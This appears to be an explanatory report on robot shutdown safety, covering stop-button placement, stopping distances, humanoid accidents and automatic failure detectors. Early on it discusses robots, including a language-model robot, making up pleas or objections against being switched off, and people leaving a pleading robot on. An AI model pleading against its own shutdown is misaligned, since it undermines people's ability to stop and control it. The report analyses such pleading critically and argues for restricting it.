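A voice can make even a car seem like a person. Brookings recounts what it calls a legend about early seat-belt reminders that spoke to drivers. Owners first showed them off to the neighbours but later resented taking orders from their cars, so the manufacturers replaced the voice with a beep. The hospital cabinet's short tone follows the same principle.

Robots that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can hold much longer conversations than Nao could in 2018. *See You Later, Alligator* (2025) studied such a robot making small talk with people during a shared task. The paper found that some participants felt obliged to answer the robot. One of them, who had exchanged ten turns with it, reported feeling guilty because it kept asking questions.

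The robot also made things up. When someone asked whether it was the robot they saw when walking past a certain archway, it said it probably was. A language model may also make up an objection to being switched off, and an objection kept people from switching off Nao. A designer who leaves out a face but adds a language model may therefore create more social pressure than the face would have. The evidence comes from individual participants' accounts, though, and the study didn't ask anyone to choose between switching the robot off and letting it talk.

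### Attachment to plain machines

Outside the laboratory, people have become attached to robots that look nothing like a person. The best-known example is the PackBot, which soldiers use for bomb disposal. Brookings reports that iRobot, the manufacturer, received boxes of shrapnel that had once been robots, with a note asking whether the company could fix them. When iRobot offered a replacement, the soldiers said they wanted the same robot back.

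The soldiers apparently cared about this faceless machine because it had gone into danger in their place, which has little to do with how it looks. These are anecdotes, however, so we can't tell from them how many units simply accepted the replacement.

A 2008 study by Cory Kidd, which Brookings also describes, compared people trying to lose weight who recorded their food and exercise with pen and paper, on a touchscreen, or on a touchscreen attached to a small robot. Everyone using paper gave up within six weeks, while almost everyone with a robot chose to continue for two more weeks. Most of them named the robot, and one avoided the researcher's calls because she didn't want to return it. The robot moved only its eyes, but it talked and told people it was nice to see them again.

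Jibo is a clearer case because it has an ABOT score, 1.4 out of 100, which means it looks almost nothing like a person. Oberlender and Erel cite a 2020 study by Carter and colleagues of what people wrote on Twitter about the end of Jibo, another home robot called Kuri, and the Mars rover Opportunity. Many wrote as they would about a person who had died, and most used "you", "he" or "she" instead of "it". But Jibo also talked and danced, and people who didn't care about it had little reason to post.

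Robot vacuum cleaners would make a good test because they have no face and millions of households own one. Hu and colleagues expect such robots to invite less social engagement than humanoids. This is reasonable, but their lamp experiment didn't test it.

In two experiments, people responded in opposite ways when told to smash robots with hammers. Horstmann and her co-authors describe one in which every participant smashed a small crawling robot called a Microbug, many of them giggling. Brookings describes another in which people did team exercises with six robotic dinosaurs and then refused to destroy them until the organisers threatened to smash all six. The dinosaurs' animal shape may explain part of the difference, but the participants had also spent time with them and decided as a group.

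### What the body adds

Researchers have to compare different robot bodies to find out whether a plain one weakens these reactions. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed each of 201 people one of three videos of people mistreating a robot. The robots were a many-legged "spider", a simple two-legged machine, and the Unitree G1, the humanoid that Siemens engineers used in their stop tests.

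People who watched the spider robot reported less anger, averaging 3.0, compared with 4.2 for the two-legged robot and 4.1 for the humanoid. The gap is more than half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Guilt followed a similar pattern, but only the two-legged robot clearly differed from the spider. Face-analysis software found more signs of anger in people who watched the two-legged robot than in those who watched either of the others, so the most human-like body didn't produce the strongest reaction on every measure.

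In a second analysis, *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined the same people's written answers. Those who had seen the spider mostly treated it as property. About 40 percent of the more tradition-minded people who had seen the other two robots supported some legal protection for robots. A few people felt sorry for the spider too, and one wrote that tearing it apart was morally acceptable but had still hurt to watch.

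These results suggest that the robot's body matters, but the videos also differed in what people did to the robots. Someone pulled the spider robot's legs off one by one, as if testing it, whereas people laughed at the other robots while kicking and pushing them. Viewers may have been more angry at the bullies than sorry for the robot, and many did criticise the people in the video. The spider robot is also shaped like an animal, so it isn't a plain machine under the appearance rule. A video of people kicking a delivery cabinet would have been a better comparison.

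Studies of how much people like robots offer more evidence that a robot's body matters. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 49 earlier studies with 3,556 participants, found that people tended to like robots more as human-likeness rose from low to medium. It couldn't test for the "uncanny valley", a supposed drop in liking for robots that look almost human, because the earlier studies had used too few such robots. Those studies also used different robots and tasks, so the pooled figures can't separate the effect of a robot's face from the effect of what it did.

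The evidence on trust is thinner. Communications of the ACM mentions research at Carnegie Mellon University in which people were much more likely to take advice from human-like robots they could empathise with. In an experiment that Brookings describes, people chose faces for robots with different jobs. They picked the most robotic face least often for a robot giving investment advice. For help with bathing, though, most people strongly preferred something that acted purely as equipment. If a human face makes people trust financial advice more, that supports the worry about overtrust, because the face doesn't improve the advice.

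People's attachment to the PackBot and Jibo shows that a plain body doesn't always stop people from treating a robot as alive, but it could still make this less common or less intense. The anger and liking results suggest that it does, but they come from ratings, and how people rate a robot may not predict whether they will switch it off.

The evidence therefore supports regulating a robot's speech and movement better than it supports regulating its shape. Banning robots from pleading for their own sake would cost manufacturers very little, and such pleading led almost a third of people to leave Nao on. The ban would need careful wording, because a robot may have a good reason to object to a shutdown. It should allow "I'm holding a patient", which warns of a risk to a person, but not "I'm scared of the dark", which claims feelings that today's robots are unlikely to have.

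### An experiment that would settle the question

Horstmann and her co-authors suggested repeating their experiment with robots that look more or less human. A convincing version would use at least three bodies, such as a cabinet on wheels, an animal and a humanoid, all with the same voice, words and task. Researchers would randomly assign participants to a body. When it was time to switch the robots off, half would plead to stay on and the other half would stay silent.

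Keeping behaviour the same across different robot bodies is hard because a robot shaped like a cabinet, for example, can't nod. Hu and colleagues point out that a nod is easy to recognise on a robot with a head and neck, but may mean something else on a more abstract shape. The researchers would have to use only actions that every body can perform, such as approaching, turning, stopping and speaking. They could then add gestures in a separate experiment.

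Participants would also need a reason to hurry. A few seconds after a participant learned where the off switch was, the robot might start pushing a tray of glasses towards the edge of a table. Nobody would be in danger, but the glasses could break if the participant waited. The researchers would record who pressed the switch, how long they took and how many glasses broke, and would include participants who never pressed it in the results.

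The experiment would need far more people than the earlier ones. If 30 percent of people gave in to a humanoid's plea, as they did with Nao, and a plain body halved this to 15 percent, researchers would need about 120 people for each body to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. All of these people would have to hear the plea. Time pressure would probably lower the share who give in, so the study would have to be even larger.

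If people stopped the cabinet much sooner than the humanoid, supporters of plain machines would have direct evidence that a robot's shape affects safety. If people took equally long to stop all three robots, the arguments for restricting human-like shapes would have to be about deception and misplaced concern, and safety rules could focus on what robots say and how they move. It's also possible that nobody would hesitate once the glasses started to slide.

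## Can the person in danger reach the switch, and will they press it?

Even someone with no sympathy for a robot must notice the danger, know which control stops the machine, reach it and decide to use it, all early enough for the robot to halt before it hits anyone. In the humanoid accidents reported so far, most of the people hurt were spectators, and no report mentions a control they could have pressed.

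### Where makers put the switch

Pepper, a humanoid on a wheeled base that shops have used to greet customers, has its emergency button on its back, just below the neck. TIAGo, a wheeled research robot with an arm, has its button on the base. Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya give both as examples of the shutdown they want on household robots, but the two positions suit different people. A nurse standing behind Pepper can press its button without bending, while a customer facing it has to reach past its arms. Someone who has fallen to the floor might reach TIAGo's button but would have little chance of reaching Pepper's.

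To press a button on the body of a two-legged robot, people would have to reach between its swinging arms and legs, so operators often rely on a remote. On the Unitree G1, the small humanoid in the Siemens trials, pressing two keys together on the handheld controller puts the joints into damping, and the robot sinks or falls. An operator can learn that combination in a minute, but a parent in the front row has no controller and wouldn't know which keys to press.

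Buttons that suit most adults may not suit people who use canes or wheelchairs. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities about delivery robots on pavements, then held four workshops that each paired a disabled person with a robotics practitioner. One cane user insisted on controls she could use without stretching or bending, because either might throw her off balance. A wheelchair user found small delivery robots harder to deal with than tall ones, since she could at least touch the top of a tall one. Two of the workshop participants had limited use of their hands, so they might be unable to press a stiff or recessed button even at the right height.

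No single button can serve all these people. A robot might need several at different heights, or a pressure-sensitive strip around its body. Some interviewees preferred to speak to the robot, which needs no free hand, though one doubted that it would understand every accent. A shouted "stop" could also fail at a show with loud music. Han and colleagues held the interviews by video call and used pictures and clips of robots, so their findings concern what people expect to need. They did not test whether the participants could stop a moving robot.

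A person pinned under a robot may be unable to reach any button, however well placed. In factories, technicians who work inside the fence carry an enabling device, a three-position switch that lets the robot move only while they hold it halfway in. The robot stops if they let go or clench their hand in fright. Because the technician doesn't have to decide anything, this is probably the best stop control anyone has designed for a person in danger, but it protects only someone who is already holding it.

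### How far the robot travels first

Suppose a robot is moving at 1 metre per second towards someone who is standing still. The person takes 1.5 seconds to notice and press a button, and the signal takes another 0.2 seconds to reach the motors. The robot then slows evenly to rest over 1 second. It travels 1.7 metres at full speed before braking begins. It averages half that speed while braking, so it covers another 0.5 metres, for a total of 2.2 metres.

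In general, with speed v, pressing time t₁, signal time t₂ and braking time t₃, the distance is

d = v(t₁ + t₂) + ½vt₃.

An automatic protective stop doesn't depend on anyone pressing a button. If its sensors and electronics take 0.2 seconds in total, the same robot stops in 0.7 metres. Someone standing 1.5 metres away would be safe, but if they had to press a button, the robot would reach them just as they pressed it.

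The table repeats the calculation for other speeds, assuming that the robot always brakes equally hard.

| Speed | Distance with a button | Distance with an automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m | 0.2 m |
| 1 m/s | 2.2 m | 0.7 m |
| 2 m/s | 5.4 m | 2.4 m |

Slowing the robot helps a great deal in both cases, and it doesn't depend on anyone's reactions. Some lawmakers have nevertheless allowed high speeds near pedestrians. Han and colleagues report that Pennsylvania lets delivery robots travel at up to 12 miles per hour and weigh 500 pounds (about 227 kg) unloaded. At that speed, a robot covers 8 metres in the 1.5 seconds before anyone presses the switch.

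ISO 13855, the international standard on where to position safeguards, uses a similar calculation for a person walking towards a machine. In its long-established form, the minimum distance between the safeguard and the danger is

S = K × T + C.

K is the person's walking speed, again taken as 1.6 metres per second. T is the time from detection until the dangerous movement ends, and C allows for how far a body part can get past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts. With the automatic stop above, T is 1.2 seconds, so K × T is 1.92 metres before adding C.

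The formula has no term for the time a person takes to decide, because it applies to safeguards that trip automatically. It also assumes that the machine stays in one place. If the robot and the person are moving towards each other, their distances must be added, so the automatic stop needs 1.92 + 0.7 = 2.6 metres plus the allowance. If a toddler is walking towards the robot at the same speed and an adult has to press the button, the toddler would cover 4.3 metres in the 2.7 seconds before the robot came to rest, and the robot would cover 2.2 metres. The total is 6.5 metres, which is longer than most living rooms.

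A safety engineer whom Han and colleagues interviewed raised almost the same case. He doubted that human intervention could achieve much if a robot ran into a toddler, and thought that small safety improvements to a machine capable of such harm would not change the risk much. He wanted strict regulation, with product recalls if necessary.

### People whose only job was the button

The 1.5 seconds assumed in the example might seem pessimistic for someone who is watching closely with a hand over the button. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes five three-day workshops in which professional dancers, some of whom wore prostheses, improvised in close contact with robot arms. One dancer moved the first arm by hand, and a second arm copied its movements beside another dancer. Each arm had its own emergency stop, and a team member watched the dancing, ready to press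 it.

In one session, a dancer was crouching under the robot's arm with their back exposed when the arm swung down and touched them lightly. The person holding the stop button tensed and grimaced, with a hand hovering over it, but did not press it. The dancer later called this one of their nicest moments with the robot. The button holder said she had felt uncomfortable but had assumed the risk was deliberate, and had wondered whether her own discomfort was a good enough reason to stop the dance.

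She turned out to be right, but she couldn't have been sure at the time. The same hesitation would have been dangerous if the dancer had misjudged the arm.

In another session, someone replayed a recorded movement on the wrong arm while a dancer was leaning back on cushions beside it, with their prostheses off. According to the transcript, the dancer drew in their arms and glanced at the button operator, while the person at the computer made a worried noise and stood up. Nobody spoke. Seven seconds later the arm turned sharply towards the dancer's legs. About two seconds after that, when it was close to the dancer's thigh, the operator pressed the button. The arm froze and nobody was hurt.

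The reachable button clearly worked in this case, but the operator had been watching intently with her hand in position, and she still took about two seconds to press it after the sharp turn. She said afterwards that she had been afraid she hadn't pressed it properly. Benford and colleagues suggest letting operators practise so that they know how a proper press feels, which would take little effort.

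The team debated whether a roboticist or a dancer should hold the button. A roboticist would recognise a strange movement sooner, but a dancer would be better at telling a planned risk from an accident. The researchers chose these scenes from hours of video because they were revealing, so the scenes show that operators hesitate but not how often. The operators hesitated even though the team had been briefed and the person holding the button had nothing else to do. A shop assistant who is also serving customers is likely to be slower.

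### The restaurant robot

In early 2026, a humanoid robot began dancing wildly beside a table at a Haidilao hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, knocking over tableware and food. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026) cites a restaurant employee who said the robot had been giving a normal greeting and dance until someone accidentally started a more vigorous routine. The company told NBC News that the robot was not malfunctioning. eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* reports that a guest had asked for it to come closer to the table, which was not its usual setting.

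Both explanations can be true. The robot apparently followed somebody's instruction in a place where it shouldn't have.

The staff had some way to control the robot but couldn't use it quickly. Futurism's *Smashing Plates* (2026) describes one employee in the video holding the robot by the back of its neck while searching through her phone, presumably for the app that controls it. It took three workers to restrain the robot, and they had to keep ducking its arms. Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* reports that the robot kept going while the staff struggled with it.

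It is less clear whether a command from the remote control ended the dance or the routine simply finished. The Daily Beast's *restaurant staff struggle to restrain dancing robot causing dining room chaos* (2026) describes employees fumbling with the remote as they tried to restrain the robot. The American Bazaar reports that the robot was apparently an AgiBot X2 and may have had a kill switch that the staff did not know how to use. TechCentral.ie's commentary *The robot didn’t go rogue* leaves open whether it had an emergency stop at all.

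A switch that nobody in the room could find was no more use to the diners than no switch at all. An obvious red button on the robot's back would probably have helped, because the employee holding its neck could have reached it, and the robot was still flailing while she searched her phone. If the button had cut the motor power, the robot might have fallen onto someone, but the strap on its neck would have given the staff something to hold it up by.

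### The kicks

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid performing martial-arts moves at an amusement park in Ürümqi, China, spun and kicked a boy in the abdomen. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* (2026) records that the robot was probably a Unitree G1, that children were standing near it without clear barriers, and that nobody had established why it kicked him. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) reports that his mother said he was not seriously hurt, but she complained that the staff were slow to react.

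The public reports do not establish who held a stop control. East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026) describes the robot taking a few steps back after the kick, standing still for several seconds and then backing away again. An operator may have commanded these movements, or they may have been the next part of the routine. The park then paused the show. A kick takes well under a second, so once the leg was swinging, nobody could have pressed a button in time to protect the boy.

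A worse accident had already happened on 12 November 2025 at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. During a show for a kindergarten class, a robot stepped forward and kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The staff member steering the robot towards her by remote control was also the person best placed to stop it. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026) reports the museum's explanation that he had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly.

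When the same remote starts and stops a robot, one person's mistake can disable both the steering and the stop. In Cupertino, someone started the wrong dance. At a technology fair in Shenzhen in 2016, an operator pressed "forward" instead of "reverse", and the robot smashed a glass window and injured a visitor, according to Sixth Tone's *Robot Goes Rogue at Shenzhen Fair, Injures Bystander*. A separate stop button in someone else's hand would at least keep the operator's mistake from disabling both.

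Other robots kept moving after something had gone wrong. Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot’s Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic* (2026) reports that a humanoid's arm hit a boy in the face during a show in a cordoned-off area in Shaanxi province in March 2026, and that the robot kept moving while its handlers rushed to restrain it. NDTV describes another that fell over at a school sports day and kept kicking at the performers around it.

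A quick stop could have shortened these incidents and the one in Cupertino, but it could not have prevented the first blow to the children in Shaanxi, Ürümqi or Xiangyang. The cordon in Shaanxi evidently stood within reach of the robot's arm. A fence set back further than the robot's arm or leg can reach, plus its stopping distance, would have protected all three children without anyone having to react.

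Operators in China know this, but they have no common rules to follow. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a report by the magazine China Newsweek, quotes Huang Nan, who runs operations at an amusement park. His park assigns each show an operator and a safety officer, who clear people away before any large movement. He said that such measures depend entirely on the operator's conscience, and that anyone who can afford a robot can enter the business. Another person in the trade told the magazine that at many venues, whether staff can trigger an emergency stop quickly depends on their experience. In Xiangyang, the operator was still in training when he steered the robot into the girl.

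### Injury records from factories

Factories have used robots for much longer, but official figures only partly show how often a reachable button saves someone. Larry Layne of NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, identified 41 deaths involving robots between 1992 and 2017 in the national census of fatal work injuries. About 83 percent involved stationary robots. In 78 percent, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

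OSHA warns that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing or adjustment, when a worker may be inside the robot's reach. Buttons on the fence or the control cabinet are then behind the worker or on the far side of the machine. A hand-held control with an emergency stop helps if the worker is holding it and sees the arm coming, but it doesn't replace locking off the power before going in.

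Another limit is that a button beside the machine may be of no use to a trapped person until somebody notices them. In one of the first robot deaths that NIOSH investigated, in Michigan in 1984, a worker found a colleague pinned between the back of a robot and a steel safety pole. The man couldn't free himself, and he died five days later.

The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in 2023 that a robot arm at Tesla's factory in Texas had pinned an engineer against a surface and drawn blood in 2021, and that another worker had pressed the emergency stop. The engineer's team had switched off two other robots before starting work but had left this one running. The emergency stop limited the injury, but switching the robot off beforehand would have prevented it.

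These cases can't provide a success rate for buttons. Death records leave out everyone a button saved, and injury records leave out every press that prevented all harm, so both make buttons look less useful than they are. The dancer whose thigh the arm nearly hit, for example, would not appear in any accident statistics. The cases seem to show only that buttons help most when a colleague is watching and the danger lasts several seconds, and least when someone is working alone within the robot's reach.

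### Why workers avoid the stop

Stopping and restarting a robot can take much longer than fixing the problem that prompted the stop. After an emergency stop, a worker may have to inspect the machine, release the button, acknowledge the fault, move the arm back to its starting position and throw away a half-finished part. Suppose this takes ten minutes and a jam takes thirty seconds to clear. With six jams in a shift, a worker who stops the robot each time loses more than an hour, compared with three minutes for one who reaches in beside the moving arm. If the supervisor counts finished parts, the worker will soon be tempted to reach in.

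Automatic stops create the same temptation, but a worker has to defeat them in advance, for example by taping a spare magnet to a door sensor so the machine runs with the door open. In a 2006 report, Germany's statutory accident insurers estimated that workers had bypassed about 37 percent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, either permanently or for some tasks. The estimate came from a survey and covers machine tools in general, so the figure for robots may differ. Still, it is too high to blame on a few reckless workers. A guard that makes normal work impossible is badly designed, and employers who let workers bypass it share the responsibility.

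The dancers had a mild version of this problem. The robot arms froze whenever someone moved them too fast or too far, which ended the improvisation. The dancers didn't disable this protection, but they spent a good deal of effort wiggling the arms to find the limit, and eventually learned to move more slowly. Benford and colleagues suggest that a robot should start to resist before it freezes, so that people can feel the limit coming. A factory robot could similarly slow down when a person approaches and stop only if the person comes closer. This would mean fewer slow restarts and give people less reason to tape over a sensor.

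Social pressure can also make an operator hesitate. The operator who stopped the arm near the dancer's thigh apologized as she did it, and later admitted she had worried about shutting the robot down while a dancer was having a great time. At a paid show, the operator would also disappoint a crowd and might damage an expensive robot by letting it fall. An employer can reduce this pressure by telling staff beforehand that nobody will blame them for a needless press, and by keeping that promise.

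### What a useful incident record would contain

A button could have prevented a collision only if the gap between the robot and the person, when the danger first became visible, was greater than the stopping distance, d. To check this, investigators should record that gap, the robot's speed, and the times at which someone noticed the danger, pressed the control and saw the robot stop. Video and the robot's log could supply most of these figures if both used the same clock.

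Investigators should also record who had a stop control, how far away it was, whether that person had practised with it, and whether the injured person could have reached any control. They should note whether the robot stopped because someone pressed the control, because a sensor stopped it or because its routine had ended. Public accounts of the Cupertino and Ürümqi incidents do not make clear why the robots stopped. In factories, investigators would also need to record whether anyone had bypassed a safeguard and how long a normal restart took.

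Accident records alone would still be misleading, because they omit presses that prevented an accident. Companies would have to log every press, along with the hours each robot worked near people. They could then compare robots with a button on the body, robots with only a remote and robots with automatic stops. Unannounced drills with a slow, padded robot could show how long staff and visitors, including visitors who use wheelchairs, take to find the switch.

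Voluntary reporting is unlikely to produce all this. The girl in Xiangyang had already lost her teeth when humanoid makers said, as Mint reported, that they knew of no serious injury. Her case became widely known only in August 2026. The company that operated the robot has since settled with her family and declined to disclose the terms, according to 三立新聞網's *5歲女童遭機器人「爆頭迴旋踢」！噴血慘斷4顆牙 官方證實：宇樹機器人* (2026). Unless a regulator asks for the robot's log, nobody outside the company may ever learn what the operator pressed or whether he tried to stop the robot.

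## Can a robot tell that it has left its intended setup?

A robot that stops itself doesn't depend on a person reacting in time. But somebody has to decide beforehand which conditions should make it stop, and the robot has to be able to detect them. An overheated motor is easy to detect, but it is very hard for a robot to recognize a scene unlike any in its training.

### Limits on a single number

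The simplest triggers for self-shutdown compare one measurement with one limit. An accelerometer in the hospital's delivery cabinet measures the direction of gravity, and the cabinet stops if it leans by more than, say, 10 degrees. For a force limit, a robot can use the current in its arm's motors, which rises when the arm pushes against something. A temperature limit needs a sensor in the motor or battery. Engineers can test these triggers by tilting, loading or heating the robot.

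Each trigger responds only to what it measures. The tilt limit detects a ramp that is too steep, but not a wet floor. The force limit works only once the arm is touching something, which is too late if the arm is holding a knife. The temperature limit detects a motor straining under a load, but a robot can run someone over without overheating its motors.

Even a tilt limit depends on the rest of the setup. The cabinet normally tips over at about 27 degrees. If staff stack heavy boxes on top and raise its centre of mass from 50 to 80 cm, it tips at about 17 degrees. A limit of 20 degrees would protect the cabinet only without the boxes.

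Some shutoff triggers detect danger only indirectly. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) describes a Japanese plant where unhooking the safety fence cut the robot's power. In 1981 a maintenance worker, Kenji Urada, climbed over the fence instead and accidentally started the arm, which crushed him. The trigger could detect an unhooked fence but not a person inside it.

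### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer halts the cabinet after five seconds without a valid message from the central computer. It does this whether the computer has crashed, a cable has been cut or the radio is jammed, so the designers don't need to foresee why the messages might stop. A drone's lost-link timeout works the same way.

The timer can't detect errors in a computer that is still running. A program can send its message every second while steering the cabinet by an outdated floor plan.

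The time limit is also a compromise. At 1 metre per second, the cabinet travels five metres before the timer runs out. A three-second limit would reduce this to three metres but cause more false trips. If the computer sends one message a second and the radio loses one in ten at random, the cabinet would lose five in a row a little less than once in a day of continuous running, but three in a row about 78 times. Real losses tend to come in clusters, for example beside the lifts, so the five-second timer would probably trip more often than this.

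### Geofences

A geofence is a boundary that the robot stores as coordinates. The robot estimates its position, usually from satellite signals when it is outdoors, and stops or turns back at the line. It needs a margin for braking and for errors in that estimate. A drone flying at 15 metres per second that slows evenly to a halt over three seconds travels 22.5 metres while braking. If its position estimate may be off by five metres, it has to start braking 27.5 metres before the line.

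A geofence detects when a robot crosses a set boundary, and anyone with the map and the flight log can check afterwards whether it did. It fails if the map is out of date or someone fakes the satellite signal. It also doesn't detect problems on the permitted side of the boundary, and without a separate list of permissions it applies the same limits to a rescue drone as to a tourist's drone.

### Checks on place, weather and load

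An intended setup usually combines several conditions. The approval for a pavement delivery robot might cover certain streets in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, with a load of up to 20 kg. The robot can check its location against a map and weigh its load with a sensor under the tray.

Rain is harder to judge. A forecast covers a whole district and a sensor on the robot covers one spot, but neither measures how slippery the paving is. The robot can estimate this by comparing how far its wheels have turned with how far it has moved, but only once it has started to slip.

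These checks catch a condition only if somebody thought of it, expressed it as a number and fitted a sensor to measure it. The number may also match the condition poorly. If a robot must not work near children and its camera recognises them by height, it will stop for some wheelchair users and keep working beside a tall twelve-year-old.

### Why an unfamiliar scene is hard to define

Many newer robots run on a policy, a control program that engineers train on recorded demonstrations instead of writing every rule by hand. The policy is dependable only in scenes similar to those in its training data. That similarity is therefore part of the robot's intended setup, but nobody can draw it on a map.

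A camera almost never records the same picture twice, so nearly every scene is new in some way. Switching on a lamp changes nearly every pixel but may not affect the task, whereas the robot may drive into a closed glass door that changed only a few pixels. The designer has to decide what counts as similar and how much difference to allow. Two competent engineers could reasonably disagree about that, but they could tell whether a robot had left a geofence by checking a map.

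Unfamiliar scenes aren't always dangerous either, because a policy can often handle them. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) designed a detector, FIPER, that combines two measurements to separate harmless novelty from approaching failure.

One is how unusual the scene is. The team takes a neural network with random, fixed settings and trains a second network to copy its output on scenes from successful runs. The copy is close for familiar scenes and poor for new ones. For a scene O, the score is

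s(O) = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖,

where g is the fixed network, f is its copy, and the bars stand for the distance between their outputs. Both networks work on the features that the policy extracts from the camera image, which filters out much of the irrelevant detail.

FIPER also measures how widely the policy's proposed next movements vary. A policy may propose passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and both can be good. But if its proposals form no clear groups, it probably has no workable plan. FIPER adds up each score over a short period and raises an alarm only when both totals are too high.

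The team sets the two limits from a few successful runs, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. In its strict form, the method guarantees that the probability of a false alarm on a new successful run under the same conditions is no higher than a chosen level. The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, because the team used no failure data. It also doesn't hold when conditions change, which is when people most need the detector. The limits that gave the best overall results were a simpler kind with no guarantee.

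### Results on physical robots

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes the usual way to score such detectors. A failed run with no alarm counts as a miss, and an alarm during a successful run counts as a false alarm. An alarm at any point in a failed run counts as a catch, even if it comes after the robot has dropped a glass.

Römer and his co-authors tested FIPER and four earlier detectors on two physical tasks, with 20 runs each. In one, a robot arm folded a rope into a pretzel. In the other, a wheeled robot with an arm pushed a chair under a table. The researchers changed the starting conditions to provoke failures. In some runs they twisted the rope about its own axis, which made it spring back after the arm had laid it down. No detector could have predicted this from the first camera image.

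The table gives the average results over ten threshold settings and five repetitions.

| Detector and what it measures | Rope: failures missed | Rope: good runs flagged | Chair: failures missed | Chair: good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans: distance from familiar scenes | 0% | 70% | 0% | 100% |
| logpZO: how probable the scene is | 46% | 24% | 0% | 17% |
| RND-A: how familiar the planned movements are | 87% | 8% | 0% | 36% |
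| STAC: whether successive plans agree | 31% | 36% | 0% | 25% |
| FIPER: unusual scene and scattered plans | 0% | 30% | 0% | 7% |

The logpZO method comes from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), which also tested failure detection on a two-armed robot folding a towel and cleaning up a spill.

FIPER did best overall, and its alarms came early, on average about a third of the way into the longest permitted run for the rope and about a quarter for the chair. But only ten of the rope runs failed, and a detector that missed a quarter of all failures would still have about a 6 percent chance of catching all ten. The team also chose each detector's settings based on their performance across the test tasks, so the figures for all five detectors probably overstate how well they work somewhat.

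PCA-kmeans flagged every successful chair run, which makes it useless for predicting failure. But the tests measured whether the robot was going to fail, while the self-stop rule is about whether it has left its setup. Because the chair's starting position varied from run to run, someone applying the rule literally might call many of those alarms correct. A detector can't determine which chair positions the approval covers, so whoever approves the robot has to specify them.

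Changing the rule for raising an alarm reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Across the team's five tasks, three of them simulated, FIPER missed 9 percent of failures and flagged 35 percent of good runs. When either measurement alone could raise the alarm, it missed no failures but flagged 95 percent of good runs. With stricter limits and both measurements required, it flagged only 16 percent of good runs but missed 28 percent of failures. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy may be too low for an assembly line, where false alarms are expensive.

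More recent work has found that a change of surroundings can disrupt the detectors themselves. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested an existing detector, SAFE, which estimates the risk of failure from a policy's internal signals. They used a robot arm with policies that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. They set SAFE's limits under familiar conditions, then introduced clutter, different lighting, and new objects and tasks.

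The detectors' F1 scores combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one policy, SAFE scored 0.41, while raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73. With the other, SAFE scored 0.75 and constant alarms would have scored 0.77. Constant alarms score this high only because about 60 percent of the runs failed. These scores are averages over nine thresholds, so they don't give a single miss rate.

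To fix this, the team included altered scenes when training the detector and setting its limits. They put a soft toy or a marker pen near the target, changed the background and reworded the instructions. This raised the scores to 0.54 and 0.81, but the first policy's detector was still worse than one that always raises an alarm. Rajaprakash and colleagues caution that performance may still drop when a robot meets a change that nobody included.

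### Why most stops may be false

A detector can be accurate by most standards and still trigger mostly false stops. Suppose a fleet runs for 10,000 robot-hours a day. On average, a robot leaves its intended setup once per 10,000 hours, the triggers catch 90 percent of these departures, and false stops occur once per 1,000 hours. The fleet then averages 0.9 warranted stops and 10 false ones a day, so only about 8 percent of stops are warranted.

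In general, if r is the rate of real departures, d the share of them that the triggers catch and f the rate of false trips, the warranted share is

rd / (rd + f).

Catching every departure would raise the share of stops that are warranted to only 9 percent. For half of the stops to be warranted, the company would have to cut false trips to 0.9 a day, or one in about 11,000 robot-hours. A robot running continuously already goes six weeks between false trips, but real departures happen only a tenth as often.

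This problem doesn't show up in the rope and chair tests because so many runs failed. If only one chair run in 100 failed and FIPER's false-alarm rate stayed at 7 percent, about seven out of eight alarms would be false.

If a restart takes ten minutes, the fleet loses 100 minutes of work a day to false trips. Staff who keep checking on robots with nothing wrong will soon ask someone to make the trigger less sensitive. Suppose an engineer raises the limit, which cuts false trips to one a day but also lowers the share of departures caught to 60 percent. Total stops drop from about 11 a day to fewer than two, and 38 percent of them are now warranted. The manager can see these improvements but not the departures that the robots now miss.

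Meanwhile, missed departures have risen from one to four every ten days. A robot doesn't stop when it misses a departure, so the list of stops doesn't include it, and the company may learn of it only when the robot hits something. A loosened limit is also harder to notice than a magnet taped to a door sensor, because an engineer can loosen it from a desk and describe the change as tuning.

### DJI's no-fly zones

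The drone manufacturer DJI openly gave up an enforced trigger, partly because it sometimes activated wrongly. DJI introduced no-fly zones in 2013. By early 2016, its app showed Restricted Zones such as Washington, D.C. in red, and the system prevented flight there, according to DroneLife (2016). Videomaker's *DJI removes geofencing No Fly Zones* reports that the system covered airports, power plants and government buildings, and recognised temporary restrictions during wildfires.

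On 13 January 2025, DJI turned these areas in the United States into "Enhanced Warning Zones" based on official maps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The app still warns pilots, but they can dismiss the warning and fly on. DJI had begun similar changes in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier (DJI, 2025).

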